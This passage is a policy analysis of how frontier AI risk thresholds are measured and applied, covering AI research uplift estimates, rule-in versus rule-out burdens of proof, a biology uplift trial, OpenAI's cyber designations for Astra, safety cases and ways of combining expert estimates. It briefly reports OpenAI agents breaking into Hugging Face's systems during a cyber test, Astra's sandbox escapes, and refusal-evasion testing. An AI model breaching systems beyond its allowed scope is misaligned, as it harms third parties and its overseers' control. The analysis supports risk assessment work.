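With an exponent of 0.7 and the larger share for algorithms, the staff's reported uplift would already have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's claim that a doubling needs about ten times that uplift, roughly 40×, matches only the least favourable combination in the table. With Redwood Research's central figures, an uplift of 40× would make progress more than five times as fast, although the formula may not hold at such extremes. Redwood Research also cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and understands that model to require an uplift of about 8× for a doubling.

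Anthropic may have meant something else by uplift. Redwood Research suspects the survey answers reflected a general impression and doubts that staff were working at four times their normal speed. Its own best guess was about 1.55×, which under the formula means progress about 1.2 times as fast. If that is right, Anthropic was correct that Mythos Preview hadn't doubled the pace of its progress, but the 4× in its system card was badly misleading. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the survey question, say how seriously it took the answers and explain its model of progress.

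Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on which statistic is used. Suppose the true uplift is lognormal with a median of 4× and an error factor of 2, and Redwood Research's central formula is exactly right. The pace of progress then has a median of 1.76 times normal, a mean of 1.80 and a 95th percentile of 2.4, with about a 25% chance that it has doubled. Mythos Preview would be below the threshold using the median or the mean but above it using the 95th percentile, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which to use.

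### An estimate from lines of code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the uplift without relying on self-reported productivity. The estimate is his own, and others at METR disagree with it. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. With an equation of the same type as Redwood Research's, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8×. The result barely changes if coding can replace other work more or less easily than he assumed, but it depends heavily on whether a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. AI systems tend to write longer programs, and people are more inclined to build things of little value when code is easy to produce. If AI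 code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, and AI helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to about 2×. His central estimate was around 2.5×, and help with work other than coding would raise it.

Kwa thought that an uplift of about 3.5× would double the speed of research, and that this might happen within a year. He took the exponent of 0.55 from Redwood Research, but his figure is well below its 5.3× because he calculated the speed of research alone. Redwood Research calculated the speed of all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs. With Kwa's uplift of 2.8×, research goes almost 1.8 times as fast, but AI progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities overall, so Redwood Research's figure is the closer match.

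Kwa also called the 4× figure from the Mythos Preview survey a median, although Anthropic had called it a geometric mean. The two can differ, and nobody outside the company can check whether they did in this survey.

Kwa's larger worry was that research could accelerate greatly before the threshold applies. Suppose that over two years the uplift reaches 3.5× while the compute available for research grows eightfold. By his formula, research would go about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling. The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, which lets Anthropic distinguish the feedback loop it fears from other causes of faster research, such as hiring or buying more compute. But people preparing for new capabilities would have just as little time whatever the cause.

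## Who has to prove that a threshold is or is not crossed

When tests can't settle whether an AI system has crossed a threshold, what the company must do depends on the burden of proof. A rule-out standard requires safeguards unless the evidence shows that the system has not crossed the threshold, while a rule-in standard requires them only once the evidence shows that it has. Inconclusive results therefore lead to safeguards only under a rule-out standard.

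### What each mistake costs

A company can make two mistakes. It can raise a false alarm, by adding safeguards to a system that hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can miss, by leaving them off a system that has. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with making the right choice in the same situation, and let p be the probability that the system has crossed. Adding safeguards then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving them off has an expected cost of p × M. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

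p > F / (F + M).

The break-even probability is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a miss. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 1/21, or about 4.8%, if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Any confidence level written into a rule implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other, even if the drafter never considered it. A rule that requires 95% confidence that a system is below the threshold triggers safeguards once the probability that it has crossed exceeds 5%, so it treats a missed crossing as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A rule that requires 95% confidence that the system has crossed reverses the ratio, which seems hard to defend for any catastrophic risk.

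M covers only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If M would be 20 times the loss from a false alarm with perfect safeguards, but the real ones stop only half the harm, the ratio drops to 10 and the break-even probability rises to 9%. The ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. A false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers, while a miss mostly harms other people. A developer that bears all the loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from a miss would see a ratio of 2 instead of 20, and would wait until p reached 33%. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the burden of proof.

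### A trial that satisfies neither standard

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

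The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

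Suppose a rule requires safeguards once AI doubles a novice's success rate. Under a rule-in standard, the trial falls far short of requiring them, because the interval includes 1 and so doesn't even establish that AI helps. Under a rule-out standard, the company would need safeguards, because the interval also includes 2. A journalist could accurately report either that AI gave novices no significant help or that scientists couldn't exclude a doubling.

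A lognormal distribution fitted to the interval gives about a 13% chance that the true multiple is above 2. What to do then depends on how bad each of the two mistakes would be.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability | Safeguards at a 13% chance of a doubling? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/19 | 95% | No |
| 1 | 50% | No |
| 5 | 17% | No |
| 20 | 4.8% | Yes |
| 100 | 1% | Yes |

The size of the uplift that the rule specifies matters as much as the costs. The same distribution gives less than a 1% chance that AI triples the success rate, so a rule with its threshold at a tripling would not require safeguards at a cost ratio of 20.

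The trial was inconclusive partly because the work was harder than expected. The researchers chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely, and then learned only that the result wasn't significant, should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts, which slightly favoured the group without AI, would lower it to just under 30%.

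Ruling out a doubling takes far more people. If 6.6% of novices succeeded with or without AI, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of excluding a doubling with 95% confidence. A rule-in standard gives a company no reason to pay for a trial that large, since a small one will rarely detect an effect. A rule-out standard does give it a reason, because a small trial will rarely exclude a doubling.

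Even a large trial would cover only the conditions it tested. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had a stocked laboratory, which makes the work easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and the models dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

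### OpenAI moves from precaution to "Critical"

While that trial was under way, OpenAI had to classify ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use software tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) defines the "High" biological threshold as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but as a precaution it treated the model as High.

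The evidence was mixed, and none of it measured what a novice could do. The model did no better than its predecessors on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts saw substantial potential for the model to help graduate students and other people with laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

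OpenAI argued that its previous models had already been on the cusp of the High threshold, and that a series of seemingly minor gains can add up to crossing it. This is sensible, because a company that asks only whether each model is significantly better than the last may cross the threshold without any single release prompting it to act.

Under the safeguards that the designation activated, ChatGPT agent had to refuse requests that might help someone make a bioweapon, and automated systems flagged suspicious ones for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's Boaz Barak said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't say for sure that it was dangerous. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. But a rule-out standard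 for capabilities doesn't achieve much if nobody has to prove that the safeguards work. An independent review, *ChatGPT Agent*, called the standard for the security measures that High is supposed to require vague, and said that outsiders had basically no way to disprove a claim to have met it.

OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 in August 2025. It still considered its models below High in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, hadn't reached that level, but that the company expected a model to do so soon. OpenAI also placed its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High.

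GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why. OpenAI looked at past incidents that did severe harm and concluded that such attacks take three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set "canary thresholds", scores that warn that a model may be High. A model that fails any of the tests probably lacks a skill it would need, but one that passes them all may still fall short of High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks used in testing, for example, have no defenders who might notice an intruder. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, so OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model was High.

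A small difference may have changed the designation. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87% on the test of that skill, while the new model scored 90%. Each model had three runs at each of 34 tasks, so the gap is about three runs in 102. That could easily be chance, and noise like this can put a score on either side of a canary threshold. This isn't a reason to think that OpenAI was wrong to act, since the old model may also have deserved the designation.

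In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". This was a firmer claim than the one in the system card, where OpenAI had said only that it couldn't be certain the model was below that level. The designation brought automated monitoring and a scheme that reserved the most advanced capabilities for trusted users.

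On 7 August 2026, OpenAI used the same wording about the highest level, Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level. One way a model can reach it is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and the announcement included no scores.

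This time the wording affected development as well as release. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the stricter controls. Its safety framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). (Some of that summer's pauses had another cause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the "preliminary evidence" about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards in training.)

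On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the earlier double negative with a direct statement that the company now believed Astra was Critical, citing new evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended web browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

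A demonstration like this can satisfy a rule-in standard, but no number of failed attempts can satisfy a rule-out standard. Deciding whether the threshold was crossed still required some judgement, because the definition refers to "many" well-defended systems and the demonstrations that OpenAI described in detail involved a browser and an operating system.

Under the rule-out standard, OpenAI began imposing controls on 7 August. A rule-in standard would have given it until 1 September, so the rule-out standard added 25 days of tighter security around a model that turned out to be Critical. We can't tell from one correct alarm how many false ones the same policy would raise. In biology, OpenAI was still "treating" its models as High in February 2026, seven months after the first precautionary designation, and had not announced that any of them definitely was High.

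OpenAI still released Astra after the Critical designation, but it had to argue that its safeguards were good enough. It said that they reduced the risk enough for release, and it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the models out of their restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

### Anthropic's less certain "does not cross"

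Anthropic's policy at the end of 2025 also relied on ruling thresholds out. The next weapons threshold beyond those covered by existing safeguards was CBRN-4 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model crosses it if it can raise a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. In November 2025, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross this threshold, but said the case for ruling it out was "less clear" than the company would like.

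The main new evidence was a trial with experts. Opus 4.5 helped them meaningfully more than earlier models had, and they scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, but the remaining errors still made their protocols unworkable. Anthropic took the result as a sign that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out the threshold with its current methods.

OpenAI and Anthropic were judging different levels of capability, so their decisions don't show that OpenAI applied safeguards when in doubt and Anthropic did not. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, while Anthropic's CBRN-4 concerns states. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 with safeguards and was deciding whether to add stronger ones. Mistakes in either direction are also more serious at CBRN-4, since missing a crossed threshold could help a government make better weapons, and adding unnecessary protections against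 such an adversary would be expensive.

A fairer criticism is that Anthropic gave no probability that the threshold had been crossed, as it gave none for automated research. If missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the stronger safeguards are worth adding at a 20% chance of a crossing but not at 1%, and Anthropic's wording is consistent with either probability.

Much of the doubt was about things other than the model. Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of the states in question, what they would need, and how a model's abilities translate into real danger, partly because it lacked access to the relevant information. More tests of Claude would not have supplied that information. A rule that makes a company prove that a threshold has not been crossed works badly when governments hold the evidence, unless they help to make the judgement.

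Both companies scored their tests in ways that suit a rule-out standard. Anthropic took the best score that any version of the model achieved during training. OpenAI counted a refusal to answer as a correct answer when deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for inability. These choices tend to overstate what a model can do, which is the safer error when a company has to show that its model is below a threshold, but not when it has to show that the model is above it.

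### How sure a safety case has to be

By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a new part of the company's process, along with a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage of development or release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make this argument, so it bears the burden of proof. Soon afterwards, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that every company should have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits. The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text,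 and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

A safety case can involve two probabilities that readers easily confuse. One may be part of the claim, such as "the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 0.1%", and the other is the assessor's confidence that the claim is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 95% of the time. That figure describes the forecaster's reliability, and the forecast may contain a separate probability.

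Under Bloomfield and colleagues' conservative bound, a developer who is 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1% can guarantee only that the mean risk is no more than about 5.1%, because a catastrophe could be certain in the other 5% of cases. Nearly all of the 5.1% comes from that remaining 5%, so claiming a lower risk barely helps. Even 95% confidence that there is no risk at all gives a bound of 5%. A developer who claims only that the risk is below 1%, but with 99% confidence, gets a smaller bound of about 2%. If a rule limits the mean risk to L, the developer needs confidence of at least 1 − L, however low the claimed risk is. A limit of one in 10,000 therefore requires at least 99.99% confidence.

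The bound is so pessimistic because it assumes that nothing is known about how bad things are if the claim is false. Tests can supply that knowledge. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose safety protection system had a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent and every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, about 46,000 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the system meets the target. The mean failure rate is then about 0.002%. If that confidence came from an argument alone, the bound on the mean would be 1%, more than 400 times as high. Two safety cases can therefore give the same confidence in the same claim but leave very different amounts of risk.

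Barrett and colleagues tried to work out how much confidence a safety case for an AI system would support. They used one fragment of a published template for arguing that a system can't do serious harm through cyberattacks. The fragment's claim is that the company would need at most seven days to notice a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. This claim depends on seven components, each with its own probability.

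Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities by two methods. One multiplies them, which assumes the components are independent. The other adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from 100%. This gives the lowest confidence consistent with the probabilities and needs no assumption about independence, although they list one. With illustrative probabilities, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three pieces of evidence, the first method gave a confidence of about 20%. The second gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

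They then worked backwards from the confidence required in the fragment. For 95%, each of the seven components needs about 99.3% by either method, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95. By the bound above, 95% wouldn't be enough for a strict limit anyway. For 99%, each component needs nearly 99.9%, and the fragment is only a small part of the whole case. Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be extremely difficult to reach for claims about how attackers and companies will behave.

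They also tried to estimate how likely particular objections to the safety case were to be right. They asked 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play experts and revise their answers over several rounds. Seven of the eight objections were rated 62% to 73% likely to be right, including the objections that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that test scores may miss real capabilities. If the eight were independent, the chance that none of them is right would be about 0.03%. Repeating the exercise gave similar answers, but 50 copies of one model share the same biases, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

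Safety cases may still be useful despite these results. Barrett and colleagues expect most of the objections to disappear or shrink with further work, and suggest that several different arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it. Two independent arguments that each have a 5% chance of failing would both fail 1 time in 400. But if there is a 2% chance that both rest on the same mistaken assumption, the confidence they provide together can't exceed 98%.

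A developer who has to prove that its own system is safe will look hardest for evidence of safety. Barrett and colleagues propose that other people try to refute the developer's argument, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

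### When every model sets off the alarm

The case against a strict rule-out standard is that every new model will eventually trigger the safeguards, whether or not it is dangerous. This happens once models reach the top scores on the available tests, because companies can then no longer use those tests to rule anything out. False alarms also do harm. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work at first, including some by people defending computer systems. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

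The objection holds against a standard under which any remaining doubt triggers action. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having crossed a threshold before anyone tests it, and any model that has crossed will pass the test. If 20% of models below the threshold also pass, a pass raises the chance to 36%. If the test is so easy that 95% of them pass, a pass raises it only to 10.5%. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a crossing in both cases uses the same words for very different levels of concern.

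With a break-even probability of 4.8%, safeguards apply in both cases, but not to every model. A model that starts with a 2% chance and passes the easy test ends up at 2.1%, so the company may release it without safeguards. The decision then depends almost entirely on the starting figure, which comes from trends, earlier models and expert opinion. A company can argue that figure down more easily than it can fake a test result. If it has to justify a low starting figure to outsiders, it has a reason to build harder tests instead.

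The break-even probability also depends on the action. If monitoring a model that turns out to be harmless is 1/99 as bad as missing a crossing, monitoring is worthwhile once the chance of a crossing reaches 1%. If a long delay is a quarter as bad as a miss, it is worthwhile only above 20%. OpenAI's response to the first evidence about Astra roughly fit this pattern. The company extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent but paused only the activities that didn't meet the new controls.

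If a measure is easy enough to carry out, a company can apply it to every advanced model instead of arguing about whether each one has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this for automated research in 2025, when it committed to writing, for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the risk report that crossing the threshold would require. A report takes some staff time, but security against the most capable states is far more expensive, so someone still has to decide how likely a crossing must be before such measures are required.

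## Fuller specifications, ranges and rules without a single probability

Drafters who want a threshold to work under wide uncertainty have three main options. They can write out every part of the rule, so that nobody picks a statistic after seeing the results. They can compare a range, rather than a single number, with the limit. Or they can stop estimating the probability of harm and tie the rule to something else.

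### What current rules leave open

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly takes the first option. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Lohn's brief on AI risk, says companies must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do. They may release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. A company therefore can't relax its standard just before a release, but it chooses the acceptable level itself.

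The Code also leaves the form of the estimate open. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company may report a score such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or a full probability distribution. Suppose a company's acceptable tier ends at 5% and its estimate is "2–8%". The Code allows this format, but two assessors could disagree about whether the company may release the model.

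The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is firmer about methods. Companies that sign it accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods or better, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The company bears the burden of proof only when it chooses its methods, so it could run the best tests available and then compare the median estimate with its limit.

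Companies that follow the Code must also add a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin must allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around or switch off. Companies' own frameworks often have no such margin. METR's template framework (2025), drawn mainly from the Code, suggests the wording "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty", which could mean a margin of any size.

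Applying a fixed margin is a poor substitute for stating which statistic the threshold applies to. Suppose a company doubles its median estimate to be safe. If the estimate is lognormal, the doubled figure is well above the mean at an error factor of 3, but below it at 10 and even further below it at 30, so the margin falls shorter as uncertainty grows.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. xAI, for example, specified harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage but gave no probability. The researchers scored 2025 texts, some of which the companies have since replaced, and SaferAI had helped one of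 the twelve companies, G42, write its framework.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement had more numbers than most. A model would cross it by bringing about an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. But if assessors estimated the speed-up at five times, with a range from three to nine, they would still have to decide for themselves whether the model had crossed the threshold.

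The low scores may partly reflect a lack of methods rather than will. A company that copied the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. But companies don't need a new method to specify "the mean" or "the 95th percentile" in a rule.

### Measuring risk against competitors

SaferAI's researchers also found baselines that depend on what other companies do. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework let the company justify a release on the grounds that it added little risk relative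 to competitors. DeepMind had also loosened its baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version compared progress with the rates of 2020–2024 and gave a doubling as an example, but the later one mentioned only "historical rates".

Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise the yearly chance of a disaster by two percentage points, and attackers need only one of them. If each company expects the other to release its model, each can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk. Both then release their models, and the yearly risk rises by two points, but neither company attributes the increase to its own model.

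A relative standard can work if the baseline starts out acceptable and doesn't get worse. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard in European transport regulation that requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. A drafter could get a similar effect for AI by fixing the baseline to a date. The Frontier Model Forum has objected that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That disadvantage is real and is a reason to apply the same rule to every company, but the two points of risk remain.

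### One threshold written out in full

Many companies have published rules like this one: "We will not release a model that gives cybercriminals meaningful uplift towards severe harm." Here is one way to fill in its seven parts, with purely illustrative numbers.

| Part | Full version |
|---|---|
| Event and period | A criminal cyberattack causes more than €1 billion in direct losses within 12 months of the model's release |
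| Baseline | Criminals have no AI model released after 1 January 2025, from any company |
| Estimate | Three outside teams, which the regulator names before testing starts, each estimate how much adding this model to the baseline would raise the chance of the event, and report the mean of their distribution |
| Statistic | The arithmetic mean of the three reports, multiplied by a safety margin of 1.5 |
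| Limit | A rise of 1 percentage point |
| Burden of proof | The threshold counts as crossed if a report is missing or the company refused a test that a team asked for |
| Action | The company holds the model back until it has added safeguards and new reports bring the figure down to the limit |

Suppose the teams report rises of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points. Under the original wording, one assessor could cite the middle figure to argue that the uplift is too small to be meaningful, while another could cite the highest to argue the opposite. Under the full version, both must average the three figures, which gives 0.87, and multiply by 1.5. The result is 1.3, so the company can't release the model.

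The margin has to cover something the teams leave out. Their means already reflect the uncertainty they expressed, so the rule should require them to judge the model as tested and leave better tools, missed abilities and failing safeguards to the margin. If the teams also allow for these, the calculation counts them twice.

Two assessors who agree may both be wrong. If the regulator had named a different third team, which reported 0.7 instead of 2.1, the final figure would have been 0.6 and the model would have passed. Every assessor would have agreed with that verdict too. Full specification moves the argument from the result to the choice of teams, the baseline and the margin. The figure of 1.3 also looks more precise than anyone's knowledge of cybercrime justifies. It is still better to argue about these choices early, before the participants know which answer would suit them.

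Exact rules also encourage people to aim at the number. Experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target (1.20 on a scale from −2 to 2), and agreed more strongly that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, the largest neutral share for any of the survey's 98 statements.

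A company that writes its own rule has reason to keep it vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, and a vague promise is harder to violate. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 exceeded them, but outsiders can no longer hold the company to them.

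Someone other than the company should therefore write the full version. The experts in the survey firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43), mildly opposed thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42), and favoured panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They agreed most strongly with the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

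A full specification of one harm also doesn't show how to add up several harms. A model that adds 0.9 points under each of five such rules passes them all, but may add up to 4.5 points in total. Ziosi and colleagues observe that company frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time. Some industries let a company offset a new risk with an equal reduction elsewhere, but nobody has a common scale for weighing ransomware losses against pandemic deaths.

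### Belief and plausibility

Lohn argues that a single probability is the wrong tool when ignorance is the main problem, and suggests two numbers instead. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

He explains them with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, which leaves four that might have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

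The same information can be written as three numbers that add up to one: evidence for the event, evidence against it, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, plausibility is the first plus the third, and Lohn calculates the probability as the first divided by the sum of the first two. Because ignorance is counted separately, weak evidence for an event doesn't count as evidence against it. If a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a man of murder, the belief in his guilt is 80%. The other 20% is ignorance rather than evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may happen to be right.

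Two people who give a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe can mean very different things.

| Evidence for, evidence against, ignorance | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The first person thinks she knows everything relevant and that the world is random. The second has almost no evidence either way, and the little there is leans three to one against. Both estimates exceed a 5% limit on probability. Only the first exceeds a 5% limit on belief, because the second person's belief is just 0.1%. Both exceed a 5% limit on plausibility, the second by far more.

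A limit on belief therefore works like a rule-in standard, and a limit on plausibility like a rule-out standard. Lohn's numbers show the difference, but a drafter still has to choose between the two standards.

The probability in the second row also depends on a convention for dividing the ignorance between the two outcomes. Lohn's formula divides it in the same proportion as the evidence, which gives 25%. Dividing it equally would give 49.9%. Lohn's formula gives odd results when all the evidence favors one outcome. If an expert has slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.15, 0, 0.85], the formula gives a probability of 100%.

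Belief and plausibility may still help to show where forecasters disagree. The sceptical and concerned forecasters whose estimates differed 250-fold, at 0.1% and 25%, could in principle have had the same belief. Lohn shows that [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the first figure and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the second. The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe, so researchers would do best to examine that evidence. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups. The concerned forecasters relied on precedents in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Their beliefs therefore probably differed as well, though nobody had asked them the questions that would settle this.

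### Two experts, four answers

When analysts combine several experts' estimates, the new numbers raise the same difficulty as the old ones. Lohn works through several interpretations of a case in which one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another, with independent evidence, is 20% certain.

If one expert gives a catastrophe 15%, the other gives it 20%, and the rest of each answer is ignorance, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If the rest is instead certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the weight on both experts agreeing on a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, the weight on both agreeing on safety is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is contradiction. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest, so belief in a catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, so belief stays at 3%. An analyst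 who considers both experts only 30% reliable would scale their evidence down before applying Dempster's rule and get a fourth answer.

| Interpretation | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of safety, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of safety, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Experts 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |

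With a 5% limit on belief, the system passes in the second and third rows and fails in the others. The choice between Dempster's and Yager's rules doesn't affect that result, but it would determine whether the system passes under a 10% limit on plausibility.

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts contradict each other almost completely. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to a catastrophic cyberattack, while another assigns 99% to an engineered pandemic and 1% to the cyberattack. The cyberattack is the only outcome that both allow, so the rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule gives it a belief of 0.01% and assigns the remaining 99.99% to ignorance, which seems much closer to the truth.

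Lohn accepts that having a variety of rules, some of which give strange results, is an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts may be worse at judging belief than probability, because analysts have had more practice with probability. He recommends only that policymakers keep asking for a probability and add two questions about the evidence. The answers would have shown whether the forecasters' 25% reflected knowledge or a lack of it.

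### Decisions based on a range

A range can't trigger an action until someone says how to compare it with the limit. If experts agree only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 15%, a 5% limit falls inside that range, so the range alone doesn't show whether the risk is above the limit.

- The worst-case rule uses the upper end, so the system fails.
- The best-case rule uses the lower end, so the system passes.
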